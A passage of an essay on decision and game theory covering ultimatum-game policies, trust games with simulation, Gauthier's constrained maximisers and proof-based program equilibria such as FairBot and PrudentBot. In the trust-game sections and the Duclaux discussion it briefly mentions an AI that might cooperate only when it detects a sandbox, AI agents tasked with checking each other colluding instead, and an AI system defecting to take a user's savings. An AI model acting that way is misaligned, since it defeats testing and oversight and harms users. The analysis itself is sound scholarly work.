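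A court can also impose a cap. Giberson's *More on Unconscionability and Price Gouging Law* discusses a case from a 2009 essay by the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg. A traveller dying in the desert promises a rescuer an enormous sum, then refuses to pay once he is home. Eisenberg says classic contract law would enforce the promise in full, but he would let the rescuer recover only part of the sum. He draws on admiralty law, which governs shipping and lets courts review contracts to rescue ships for fairness. Courts allow much larger payments to professional salvage crews, who have invested in being ready, than to a ship that happened to be passing.

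Such a rule would protect a passenger who knew nothing about the driver. It would also help a CDT passenger, whose promise would now be worth something to a selfish driver, at least up to the legal limit. Giberson is unpersuaded and thinks the old idea of a just price has proved an awful way to run a market. One risk, given the calculation above, is that a selfish driver will drive on if the court's limit is below what she needs to make the trip worthwhile.

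### Accepting unfair offers at random

When the driver names a price and won't haggle, she and the passenger are playing an ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer offers a responder a split of $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If he refuses, neither gets anything.

*Ultimatum Game*, a reference article that sets out Yudkowsky's view, compares how the theories handle this game. A CDT responder accepts $1 because it is better than nothing. So does an EDT responder, who has already seen the offer and so learns nothing about it from his own reply. A proposer who can read either of them offers $1 and keeps $9. But an updateless responder can adopt the policy of refusing anything below $9. A CDT or EDT proposer who reads this policy can do no better than offer $9 and keep $1. The proposer does badly here because she adjusts her offer to a policy that the responder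 chose for its effect on that offer.

If both players reason this way, each tries to commit before the other, and it is unclear who wins. Yudkowsky informally suggests that the responder accept any fair offer, but accept unfair ones just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. Suppose there are 12 units to divide and the responder considers 6:6 fair. If the proposer offers 5 and keeps 7, the responder accepts with a probability slightly under 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6, which a fair offer would have brought her. In general, if her fair share is F and she asks for a larger share s, he accepts with a probability just under F/s. He can lower this probability a little more for greedier proposals, so that her expected payoff falls slightly as she asks for more.

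| Proposer keeps : responder gets | Chance of accepting (just under) | Proposer expects (just under) | Responder expects | Expected joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 : 6 | accepts for certain | exactly 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 : 5 | 85.7% | 6 | 4.29 | 1.71 |
| 8 : 4 | 75% | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 : 3 | 66.7% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 11 : 1 | 54.5% | 6 | 0.55 | 5.45 |

The rule falls between refusing every offer below 6, which would leave both players with nothing whenever they disagreed slightly about fairness, and accepting every offer, which would bring the responder offers of 1. But if the proposer sincerely thinks that 7:5 is fair, one deal in seven fails, though both players would have preferred any of the splits to failure. Yudkowsky proposed the rule in response to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that a bargaining method can't both avoid all such failures and give nobody a reason to lie about what they want.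 *Cooperative Oracles* later generalised an early version of the approach to games with more players, giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited.

The rule also loses deals with proposers who don't respond to it. A selfish driver whose fare has been the same for years will not lower it because some passengers refuse, so refusing her only gets the passenger killed. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, which recommends a rule of this kind, points out that FDT agents by default get out of the way of a boulder if doing so doesn't affect whether more boulders come. *Ultimatum Game* likewise advises against refusing the "offer" of a field because it yields an unfair amount of grain. The responder therefore has to judge whether someone chose the offer with his policy in mind, which is the same judgement the passenger had to make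 about the driver.

If proposers can't tell responders apart, responders who are more willing to accept low offers also hurt the firmer ones. Suppose a firm responder accepts $3 out of $10 with 70% probability. A proposer who offers him $3 expects $4.90, which is less than the $5 she would get from an even split. If soft responders accept $3 with 90% probability, she expects $6.30 from them. Offering everyone $3 then earns her more than an even split as long as more than one responder in 14 is soft. To make low offers unprofitable again, the firm responders must refuse them more often, and so lose more deals.

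Human responders refuse more often than the rule requires. *Ultimatum Game* reports one set of results in which people accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers. A proposer facing them would earn an average of $4.80 by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4 and only $3.15 by offering $3. People are also much more willing to accept $2 when they know that the proposer could not have offered more, which suggests that they are reacting to her choice and not just to the amount. This is weak evidence that people follow anything like FDT, because the players in these experiments can't read each other's procedures, and wanting a reputation for rejecting bad deals could produce similar behaviour.

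The responder also needs a random draw that the proposer cannot predict. Suppose he draws a number between 0 and 1 and accepts any split whose acceptance probability exceeds it. A proposer who knew the number in advance would ask for the largest share he would accept. If she had to ask for whole units, she would keep about 9.4 of the 12 on average and never be refused. The rule protects him only against readers who see his probabilities but not the number he draws.

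The rule can be brutal in the desert. Suppose the passenger considers $1,000 a fair price and a decent driver asks for $2,000. She would gain $1,001 at the fair price and $2,001 at her own, so the rule lets him accept with a probability of only about 50%. He would face an even chance of death because of an extra $1,000. A driver who reads him accurately would never ask for $2,000, but one who slightly overestimated his willingness to pay might. The rule discourages people from asking for more than a fair share, but it doesn't determine what that share is. If he defines fairness as an equal split of the gains, he will pay about $500,000 to somebody who would have driven him for free.

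### Paying to simulate the other player

In the cases so far, the reader has always chosen to read its counterparty and has given up nothing to do so. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player may give up some of her payoff to simulate the other, and so learn the other's move before making her own. The paper treats Parfit's hitchhiker as a variant of such a game, but notes that the philosophical literature usually fixes the predictor's behaviour in advance, whereas the simulator in these games is a player with her own interests.

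In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, it takes her savings and the profit, so she loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she walks away, neither gains nor loses anything. Without simulation, Bobble would have its system defect if she trusted it, so she walks away.

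Now let Alice pay $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox and see what it will do. Reliable cooperation is still not an equilibrium. If Bobble always cooperated, she would save the fee and trust it blindly, and then Bobble would do better to defect. Instead, there is an equilibrium in which both randomise:

- Bobble defects with probability 7%. Trusting blindly is then worth 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 to Alice, and simulating is worth 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, which is the same.
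- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Defecting then brings Bobble 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000, which is what it gets by cooperating.

Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. If simulation became cheaper, Alice would still simulate 5/6 of the time, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble would defect less often, and only 1% of the time at a fee of $1,000. Some defection must remain, because a reader has no reason to pay for a simulation if the other player never defects.

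Kovařík and colleagues prove that this generalises. They define a generalised trust game as one in which both players would do strictly better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the player who can be simulated could first commit to a definite action. In any such game, barring certain ties, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, there is an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game. The player being simulated mostly takes the action it would have committed to, and deviates just often enough to make simulation worthwhile. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will reach this equilibrium. In the example, Bobble defecting and Alice walking away without simulating is still an equilibrium.

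Simulation can do harm when trust is not the only obstacle. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it can never help the player being simulated. In other games, it can hurt both players. Suppose two founders could each earn 100 from a joint business, but one must protect his share with a password. If the other can easily simulate his choice of password, she will steal the money, so he will not agree to the business.

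Surprisingly, being able to simulate can make a player worse off. In the following game, the row player is the simulator and her payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which is better for him whatever the row player does. She responds with Down, so he gets 1 and she gets 2. If he is sure that she will simulate him and play her best response, he chooses Right, because she will then play Up, giving him 2 and her 1. A decent driver is in the row player's position when she meets a passenger who knows that she reads people. She will respond as well as she can to whatever policy she finds, so he can choose the policy that suits him and leave her with her $1.

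There is no simple general test for whether simulation helps or harms. Kovařík and colleagues show that it is computationally hard (co-NP-hard) to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. But for games with randomly drawn payoffs, where simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly, one can find all the equilibria quickly.

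### When the reader sees only the odds

In these games, the simulator learns exactly what the other player will do, even if he randomises. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that she learns only the probability of each of his possible actions, and this removes the mutual benefit in the basic trust game.

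In their version, Bob sends a robot to ask Alice for an investment of $100,000. If she trusts it and it cooperates, each gains $20,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains the same amount. She can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn how likely it is to cooperate. Instead of a robot that always cooperates, Bob could send one that cooperates 99% of the time, and she would still trust it after simulating it. He can keep lowering the rate because she has already spent the $2,000 when she decides, so she will trust any robot that gives her a non-negative expected gain. The limit is 100/120, or about 83.3%, where she breaks even on the investment but loses the fee. She foresees this and doesn't simulate, and without simulating she doesn't trust the robot.

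Kovařík and colleagues extend this result to every game in which the simulated player sees the simulator's move before he responds, provided he never picks a response when another would be better for both. Because he can answer each move separately, he can respond as harshly as possible to every move except the one he wants the simulator to make, without making that move less attractive. He can then reduce what he gives her for that move until she gets no more than she could have guaranteed herself anyway. Paying to simulate him would leave her with less than that, so she doesn't pay, and simulation creates no equilibrium that is better for both. The basic trust game fits this description, since Bob's choice matters only if Alice trusts him, and he may as well wait until she has.

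Alice is in the position of a CDT responder in the ultimatum game. Bob offers her as little as she will accept, and she accepts it because the alternative is nothing. Both papers assume that the simulator always responds with whatever is best for her at that point. If she could instead hold to a policy of walking away from any simulated robot that might defect, there would be an equilibrium in which 98% of the time Bob sends a robot that always cooperates, and 2% of the time he sends one that always defects. Alice would simulate the robot 80% of the time and otherwise trust it without simulating. She would gain $17,600 on average and he would gain $20,000. But she would have to walk away from a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, even though trusting it is worth $18,800 to her. Like the passenger's cap, the policy works only if Bob knows about it and she would stick to it.

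She can manage without such a policy if she can trust Bob partially and his robot can't tell how far she trusts it. Suppose partial trust brings each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates, but costs her $25,000 and brings Bob $25,000 if it defects. Bob can no longer push the cooperation rate down to 83.3%, because below 75/85, or about 88.2%, Alice prefers partial trust, which is worth less to him. At 88.2%, full trust is worth about $5,900 to her, enough to cover the fee. In equilibrium, Bob sends a robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time in 92% of cases and one that always defects in the other 8%. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. On average, she gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version for games with several levels of trust, provided that full trust is valuable enough to the simulated player and some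 lower level offers the simulator a better ratio of gain to risk. If the robot could see her level of trust, Bob could tailor its behaviour to each level and the benefit would disappear again.

Hiding the outcome of a random choice can also help both players. A founder who picks his password at random is safe from a partner who learns only how he picked it, so the joint business can go ahead. Simulating probabilities also helps in some games where the players must coordinate on one of several ventures and then trust each other to carry it out.

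These results all assume that a player behaves the same way in simulation as in the real interaction. A company could supply false source code or alter the program afterwards, and a capable enough program might recognise that it is in a sandbox and cooperate only there.

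## One-shot prisoner's dilemmas between programs that read each other

In the trust games with simulation, only one player reads the other. When both can read, each may want to base its move on the other's, and neither has a settled move for the other to find. The prisoner's dilemma is the usual game for studying this problem. These are the payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
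|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The players meet only once, so neither can punish the other later.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Gauthier's case for keeping fair agreements starts from the prisoner's dilemma. He was answering the "Foole", a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who thinks one should keep an agreement only when doing so is in one's interest. Gauthier calls such a person a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too, and otherwise defects.

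The Foole, a straightforward maximiser, does better than a constrained maximiser when nobody notices his disposition, but worse when everyone can see everyone else's. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. If they take everyone they meet for one of their own, the Foole averages 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. A constrained maximiser who cooperated only with other constrained maximisers would average 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. If all dispositions are visible, the constrained half defect against the Foole and he gets 1, while a constrained maximiser still averages 2.

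Real people are neither fully visible nor fully hidden. Gauthier assumes that they are "translucent", so that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out the resulting calculation. It uses a scale on which exploiting a cooperator is worth 1 and being the victim is worth 0. The other symbols are:

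- u′, the payoff when both defect
- u″, the payoff when both cooperate, which is more than u′ and less than 1
- r, the share of constrained maximisers in the population
- p, the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate
- q, the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one fails to recognise him while he recognises her, so that he exploits her

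Everyone gets u′ by default. A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ when she meets and recognises another, which has probability rp, and loses the whole of u′ when a straightforward maximiser exploits her, which has probability (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ when he exploits somebody, which has probability rq. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

- constrained: u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′
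- straightforward: u′ + rq(1 − u′)

The first is larger when rp(u″ − u′) > rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′. Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives the condition that Esmaeili quotes from Gauthier:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)).

If u′ = 1/3, u″ = 2/3 and r = 1/2, the two terms are 2 and 1, so constrained maximisers must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall victim to a cheat. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, u′ is 1/5 and u″ is 3/5, so at r = 1/2 the ratio must exceed 2.5. If p is 60% and q is 20%, constrained maximisers average 1.5 on the original payoff scale and straightforward maximisers average 1.4. If q rises to 30%, constrained maximisers average 1.45 and straightforward maximisers average 1.6.

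Gauthier leaves out one kind of mistake, in which a constrained maximiser takes another for a cheat and defects against her. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model. With these payoffs, leaving it out makes Gauthier's condition slightly too strict, because the two people involved get 5 and 0, an average of 2.5, whereas Gauthier counts only 1 for each of them.

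Franssen objects, more seriously, that the argument works only for one person joining a population that follows fixed rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose. Suppose p is three times q. With our payoffs, a constrained maximiser then does better than an unconstrained one if more than a third of the population is constrained, and worse if less than a third is. The population is therefore stable if everyone is constrained or if no one is, and we can't tell from Gauthier's condition which to expect.

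### Choosing a program and being one

In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh describes Gauthier as arguing first that it is rational to acquire the disposition, and second that it is rational to act on it once acquired. Parfit aimed his coconut case at the second step. Koons observes that the first step assumes people can alter their own decision procedures.

In a game between computer programs, an author chooses each program, and the program then makes a move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry argues that conditional strategies are more convincing as designs for a player than as intentions formed during the game, because nobody has reason to expect a player to carry out an intention it would do better to ignore.

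Suppose two players each submit a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes this as an ordinary equilibrium of the "meta-game" of choosing which program to play. Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, just as mutual defection is an equilibrium of the original game, but in other program equilibria both programs cooperate.

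An author who follows CDT can help bring about one of these. If the other author has submitted a conditional cooperator, the CDT author gets 3 by submitting one too and 1 by submitting a program that always defects. The other program reads her code, so her code causes its response. CDT therefore recommends submitting a conditional cooperator, but only if the other program has not yet read her code, as with the hitchhiker's bank order.

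She would not want to submit a program that itself reasons by CDT. By the time such a program runs, its opponent already has its source code, and nothing the program does can change that code. It therefore treats its opponent's move as fixed, calculates that defecting is better by 1 or 2 points, and defects. A conditional cooperator can work this out from the code, so it defects too, and both get 1 point.

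One exception is a CDT program whose opponent simulates it and copies the simulation's move. The program has no way to determine whether it is the simulation or the real player. If it gives each possibility a probability of one half and maximizes the expected real payoff, it cooperates. In the simulation, cooperating causes the opponent to cooperate, which raises the real payoff by at least 3 points, while in the real game cooperating lowers it by at most 2. This reasoning doesn't apply if the opponent studies the code without running it.

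### Recognising a copy

The simplest conditional cooperator is CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one author switched to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot would defect and that author would get at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. J. V. Howard described a program like this in 1988.

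CliqueBot's cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* points out that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change its behavior, makes the other defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could supply a list of approved programs, but would then have to do all the reasoning about whom to trust.

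Rules that refer directly to the opponent's move have a different problem, which is that they may not determine what the players do. If one player's rule is "do what the other does" and the other's is "do the opposite of what the other does", no pair of moves satisfies both. If both rules are "do what the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy them, and the rules don't determine which occurs. Simulation doesn't solve this, because two programs that each begin by simulating the other will never finish.

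### Cooperating on proof

FairBot, the main program that Barasz and colleagues study, receives its opponent's source code and searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic (Peano arithmetic), that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. Arithmetic can express facts about programs because one can encode any program as a number.

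It isn't obvious what FairBot does when it plays a copy of itself. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that FairBot cooperates, which looks circular, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent with its code. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show that it cooperates. His proof uses a theorem from 1955 by the logician Martin Löb. According to Löb's theorem, if a formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. The argument goes as follows:

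1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If P had a proof, FairBot's search would find it and FairBot would cooperate, so P would be true.
3. Step 2 follows from FairBot's code alone, so arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove P.
5. So a proof of P exists. Each copy finds it and cooperates.

Step 2 assumes only that FairBot would react to a proof of P, not that one exists. The fourth step is the surprising one. To see why Löb's theorem holds, let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then P is true". Arithmetic can express self-referential sentences like this. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove both L and "L has a proof", and together these give it a proof of P. By step 3, P is then true. We have shown that if L has a proof, then P is true. This is L itself, so we have proved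 L. Since L has a proof, P is true. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves P.

The reasoning also works for two FairBots with different code. A proof that the first cooperates would make the second cooperate, and vice versa, so a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, both therefore cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that the two programs can be written in different programming languages and even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided the systems have enough in common.

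FairBot cannot be exploited, which would mean getting 0 for cooperating with a defector. It cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent cooperates, and that proof is correct if the axioms of arithmetic are sound. It therefore gets at least 1 against every opponent. A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out to show with the same use of Löb's theorem. A program that replaced one of the pair would get at most 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

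This protection depends on seeing the code that determines the opponent's move. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that receive only partial information about each other. Suppose each player can always swap in a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player likes. They prove that deterministic program equilibria then produce only the outcomes of the original game's equilibria, which here means mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues worry about cooperation because AI agents that are supposed to check on one another could use it to collude.

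### DupocBot and CupodBot

FairBot may search forever, so a practical version needs a limit. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is a version of FairBot that checks every proof of up to k symbols and defects if none shows that its opponent cooperates.

Two DupocBots cooperate whenever k is large enough, as a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs shows. One might expect them to defect because an endless regress of each proving that the other proves something would never fit in k symbols, but the argument does not use that regress. Duclaux and colleagues checked this result, and the others here that they prove, in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. Earlier work had assumed that the system can verify a proof with a second proof whose length is proportional to that of the first. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, in which the second proof's length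 grows as a power of the first's, and showed that it is sufficient. They know that a large enough k exists but have not calculated one, and searching every proof up to that length would be impractical.

CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") reverses the default. It searches for a proof that its opponent defects and cooperates if it doesn't find one. With a large enough proof-search budget, two CupodBots defect against each other. If there were a proof that CupodBot defects against itself, CupodBot would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The two CupodBots therefore get 1 each, whereas two programs that defect unless they find a proof of cooperation get 3 each.

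In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell posed the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system using a symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. Their system consists of Peano arithmetic and an axiom that numbers the two actions 0 and 1 without saying which is which, so making the same swap throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. If the two programs have the same budget, one program's search therefore succeeds exactly when the other's does, and they make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

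DupocBot therefore gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0 at every budget. CupodBot can never exploit an opponent this way, because it defects only when it has a proof that its opponent defects.

### Defecting against unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault. They point out that almost anything can be described as an unconditional cooperator. For example, a cold virus "cooperates" with you by not mutating into something worse, but you wouldn't return the favor by infecting your friends.

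Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and like FairBot it can't be exploited. The philosopher Peter Danielson had earlier distinguished two similar programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his version of Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates with unconditional cooperators, whereas his "reciprocal cooperator" takes advantage of them.

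PrudentBot needs to check how its opponent treats a third party. Suppose a program's decision depends only on what it can prove about how its opponent treats it. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, just as an unconditional cooperator does. The program can't tell the two apart, so it has to cooperate with both.

The second check is harder than the first. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search fails, which means proving that arithmetic contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so the second check requires a proof that arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so PrudentBot makes the second check in a stronger system that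 adds the consistency of arithmetic as an axiom.

A version with a single limit on proof length for both checks has more trouble, because proving that a search failed can take more symbols than the search allowed. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a PrudentBot cooperates with itself only if the proof system can prove, in about n symbols, that it contains no contradiction of length up to about n. Nobody knows whether it can. If it can't, two of these PrudentBots defect and get 1 each.

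### How CDT, EDT and FDT programs compare

The table gives each program's payoff against four opponents. The opponent gets 0 when the program gets 5, and otherwise gets the same payoff as the program. PrudentBot and FairBot have unlimited proof searches, and FairBot can prove what the CDT, EDT and FDT programs do.

| Program | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Exact copy | FairBot |
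|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EDT | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| FDT | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

All three theories recommend defecting against the unconditional programs. The program's choice neither causes the opponent's move nor provides evidence about it, and the opponent's move doesn't depend on the program's decision procedure.

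As in the earlier dilemma between copies, a CDT program defects against its copy and gets 1, while EDT and FDT programs cooperate with theirs and get 3. An EDT program can also cooperate with an inexact copy. If the copy matches the program's choice with probability m, whichever choice the program makes, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3m and defecting has one of m + 5(1 − m), so the program cooperates when m exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. An FDT program has the same threshold if the match comes from a shared procedure, but defects if the match is only a statistical regularity.

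FairBot cooperates with the EDT and FDT programs only because they cooperate with it. An FDT program calculates that if its procedure returned "defect", FairBot would have found no proof of cooperation and would defect too, giving a payoff of 1. If its procedure returned "cooperate", the payoff would be 3.

An EDT program reaches the same result only if it decides before it has worked out what FairBot does. If it first proved that FairBot cooperates, it would condition on that fact, compare 5 with 3, and defect, just as it takes both boxes when it can see that they are full. FairBot then couldn't prove that the EDT program cooperates, so it would defect too, and both would get 1. The order doesn't matter for an FDT program, because it doesn't condition on what it has worked out.

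The FDT and PrudentBot rows are identical, but the two programs differ when the evidence is incomplete. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds proof, while an FDT program cooperates whenever that has the higher expected payoff. Suppose an FDT program's opponent is FairBot with probability g and otherwise an unconditional defector, and the program can't tell which. Cooperating yields 3g on average and defecting yields 1, so it cooperates whenever g is above one third. If g is 40%, it averages 1.2 but gets 0 in 60% of its games. A program that required proof and found none would defect and get 1 every time.

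An opponent that randomises can take advantage of this. For example, a program might always defect against defectors but cooperate only 34% of the time with programs that cooperate with it. If an FDT program takes this rule as given, its expected payoff is 1.02 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Its opponent averages 0.34 × 3 + 0.66 × 5 = 4.32. FairBot and PrudentBot find no proof of cooperation, so they defect and both sides get 1. An FDT program should also defect if it knows that the opponent's programmer chose 34% after reading it and would otherwise have chosen a higher probability. This is the same problem as the decent driver's pricing. Barasz and colleagues expect probabilistic versions of their programs to face all the complications of bargaining, which also arise in games such as Chicken, where the players prefer different outcomes.

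No program does best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. To get 3 from TrollBot, a program must be willing to accept 0 from DefectBot. They think one shouldn't expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they have no formal way to exclude it. They also say their theorems don't show that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because real agents rarely exchange reliable source code and the proof searches might take impossibly long.

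### Supposing an output the procedure does not have

An FDT program playing its copy supposes first that its procedure returns "cooperate" and then that it returns "defect". The procedure is a mathematical function with only one output for this input, so one of these suppositions is mathematically false, like 2 + 2 = 5. A CDT agent only has to suppose that it performed a different act, which is possible. Schwarz doubts that anyone can make good sense of the impossible supposition that FDT requires.

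Mathematicians sometimes reason from impossible suppositions, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive a contradiction. They then accept everything that follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz points out that if FDT's suppositions work this way, supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem implies that the second box is empty, that it contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square. Likewise, an FDT program that in fact cooperates could conclude that if it defected, its copy would both defect and cooperate.

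The program could avoid this by not drawing every conclusion that follows from its beliefs. It would then be certain of its supposition and also of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. Schwarz objects that its beliefs would no longer obey the laws of probability, under which anything that follows from a certainty is also certain. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT can use James Joyce's theorem, which derives expected utility maximisation from more basic constraints on preference, but the theorem assumes that beliefs remain coherent under a supposition.

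Schwarz also asks what the program should hold fixed when it considers a choice. Suppose it will meet its copy once and an unconditional cooperator twice. Normally it would cooperate with the copy and defect in the other two games. But if it must assume that cooperating with its copy means also cooperating with the unconditional cooperator, then cooperating gains 2 points in one game and loses 2 in each of the others. The program would then defect against its copy because of what it does in the other games. FDT needs a rule that prevents this, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't give one.

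Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't just suppose that it is the kind of agent that cooperates in this situation. That could have been true, so the agent avoids the problems of supposing something impossible. This works when the other program reads the agent or was copied from it, because a different kind of agent would have given it something different to read or copy. But suppose two people independently write programs that compute the same function. If the first program had been a different kind of agent, the second would be unchanged, so this supposition gives the first no reason to cooperate. FDT's defenders want the two programs to cooperate, and they would have to give that up to avoid the impossible supposition.

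Provability helps with part of the problem. FairBot only searches for a proof about its opponent, so it never has to evaluate what would happen if it acted differently. Barasz and colleagues define a class of "modal agents", including FairBot and PrudentBot, that decide solely by what they can prove about how their opponent treats them and certain simpler programs. There is a mechanical way to work out what any two modal agents do against each other, which an author can use to compare submitting FairBot with submitting PrudentBot. But this compares two different programs, either of which the author could really submit, so it doesn't require supposing anything impossible.

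A program might compare its options by looking for proofs of statements such as "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". But logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. Critch, Dennis and Russell described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its cooperation implies its opponent's defection. They thought it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough proof-search budget, it defects against every opponent.

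The argument uses Löb's theorem again. If there were a proof that DIMCID defects, there would also be a proof of the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because the first part of that statement would be provably false. DIMCID would find this second proof and defect. So a proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The statement is true only because DIMCID never cooperates, and it holds against any opponent. Against DupocBot, DIMCID defects and both programs get 1.

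A companion program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Duclaux and colleagues show that no opponent can exploit it. When CIMCIC cooperates, the "if" part of the proven implication is true, so the opponent must cooperate too. Such proofs are therefore reliable about the option a program takes, but an implication about an option it rejects may hold only because its "if" part is false. CIMCIC checks only what follows from cooperating, so it also cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and misses the 2 extra points it would get by defecting. To avoid that, it would have to work out what would happen if it defected, which FDT requires for every rejected option.

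Limiting the search is not enough to avoid the misleading proof, even though a program that has not yet worked out what it will do can treat both options as open. DIMCID's search is limited, and it still finds the proof. Schwarz remarks that the difference between mathematical truth and provability won't rescue FDT, and DIMCID supports this for ordinary "if" statements. The 3s in the FDT row therefore depend on an assumption about how the copy and FairBot would respond if the procedure's output were different. The assumption is easy to accept for an exact copy, but neither FDT nor provability logic yet provides a way to calculate how a program that shares only half of the FDT program's code would respond.

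## What simulated populations and program tournaments show

The payoffs so far assume an agent facing a specified counterparty. An agent's overall performance depends on which counterparties it meets, and in some populations that mix changes over time as types that do well become more common. Several researchers have simulated such populations or had programs that read each other play many games. Only one of the studies below compares decision theories. The others compare conditional strategies, and a programmer could submit any of these regardless of which decision theory she followed.

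### CDT and FDT agents in a breeding population

In an early direct comparison, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) had CDT and FDT agents compete in three games. Topper left out EDT, citing its problems and unpopularity.

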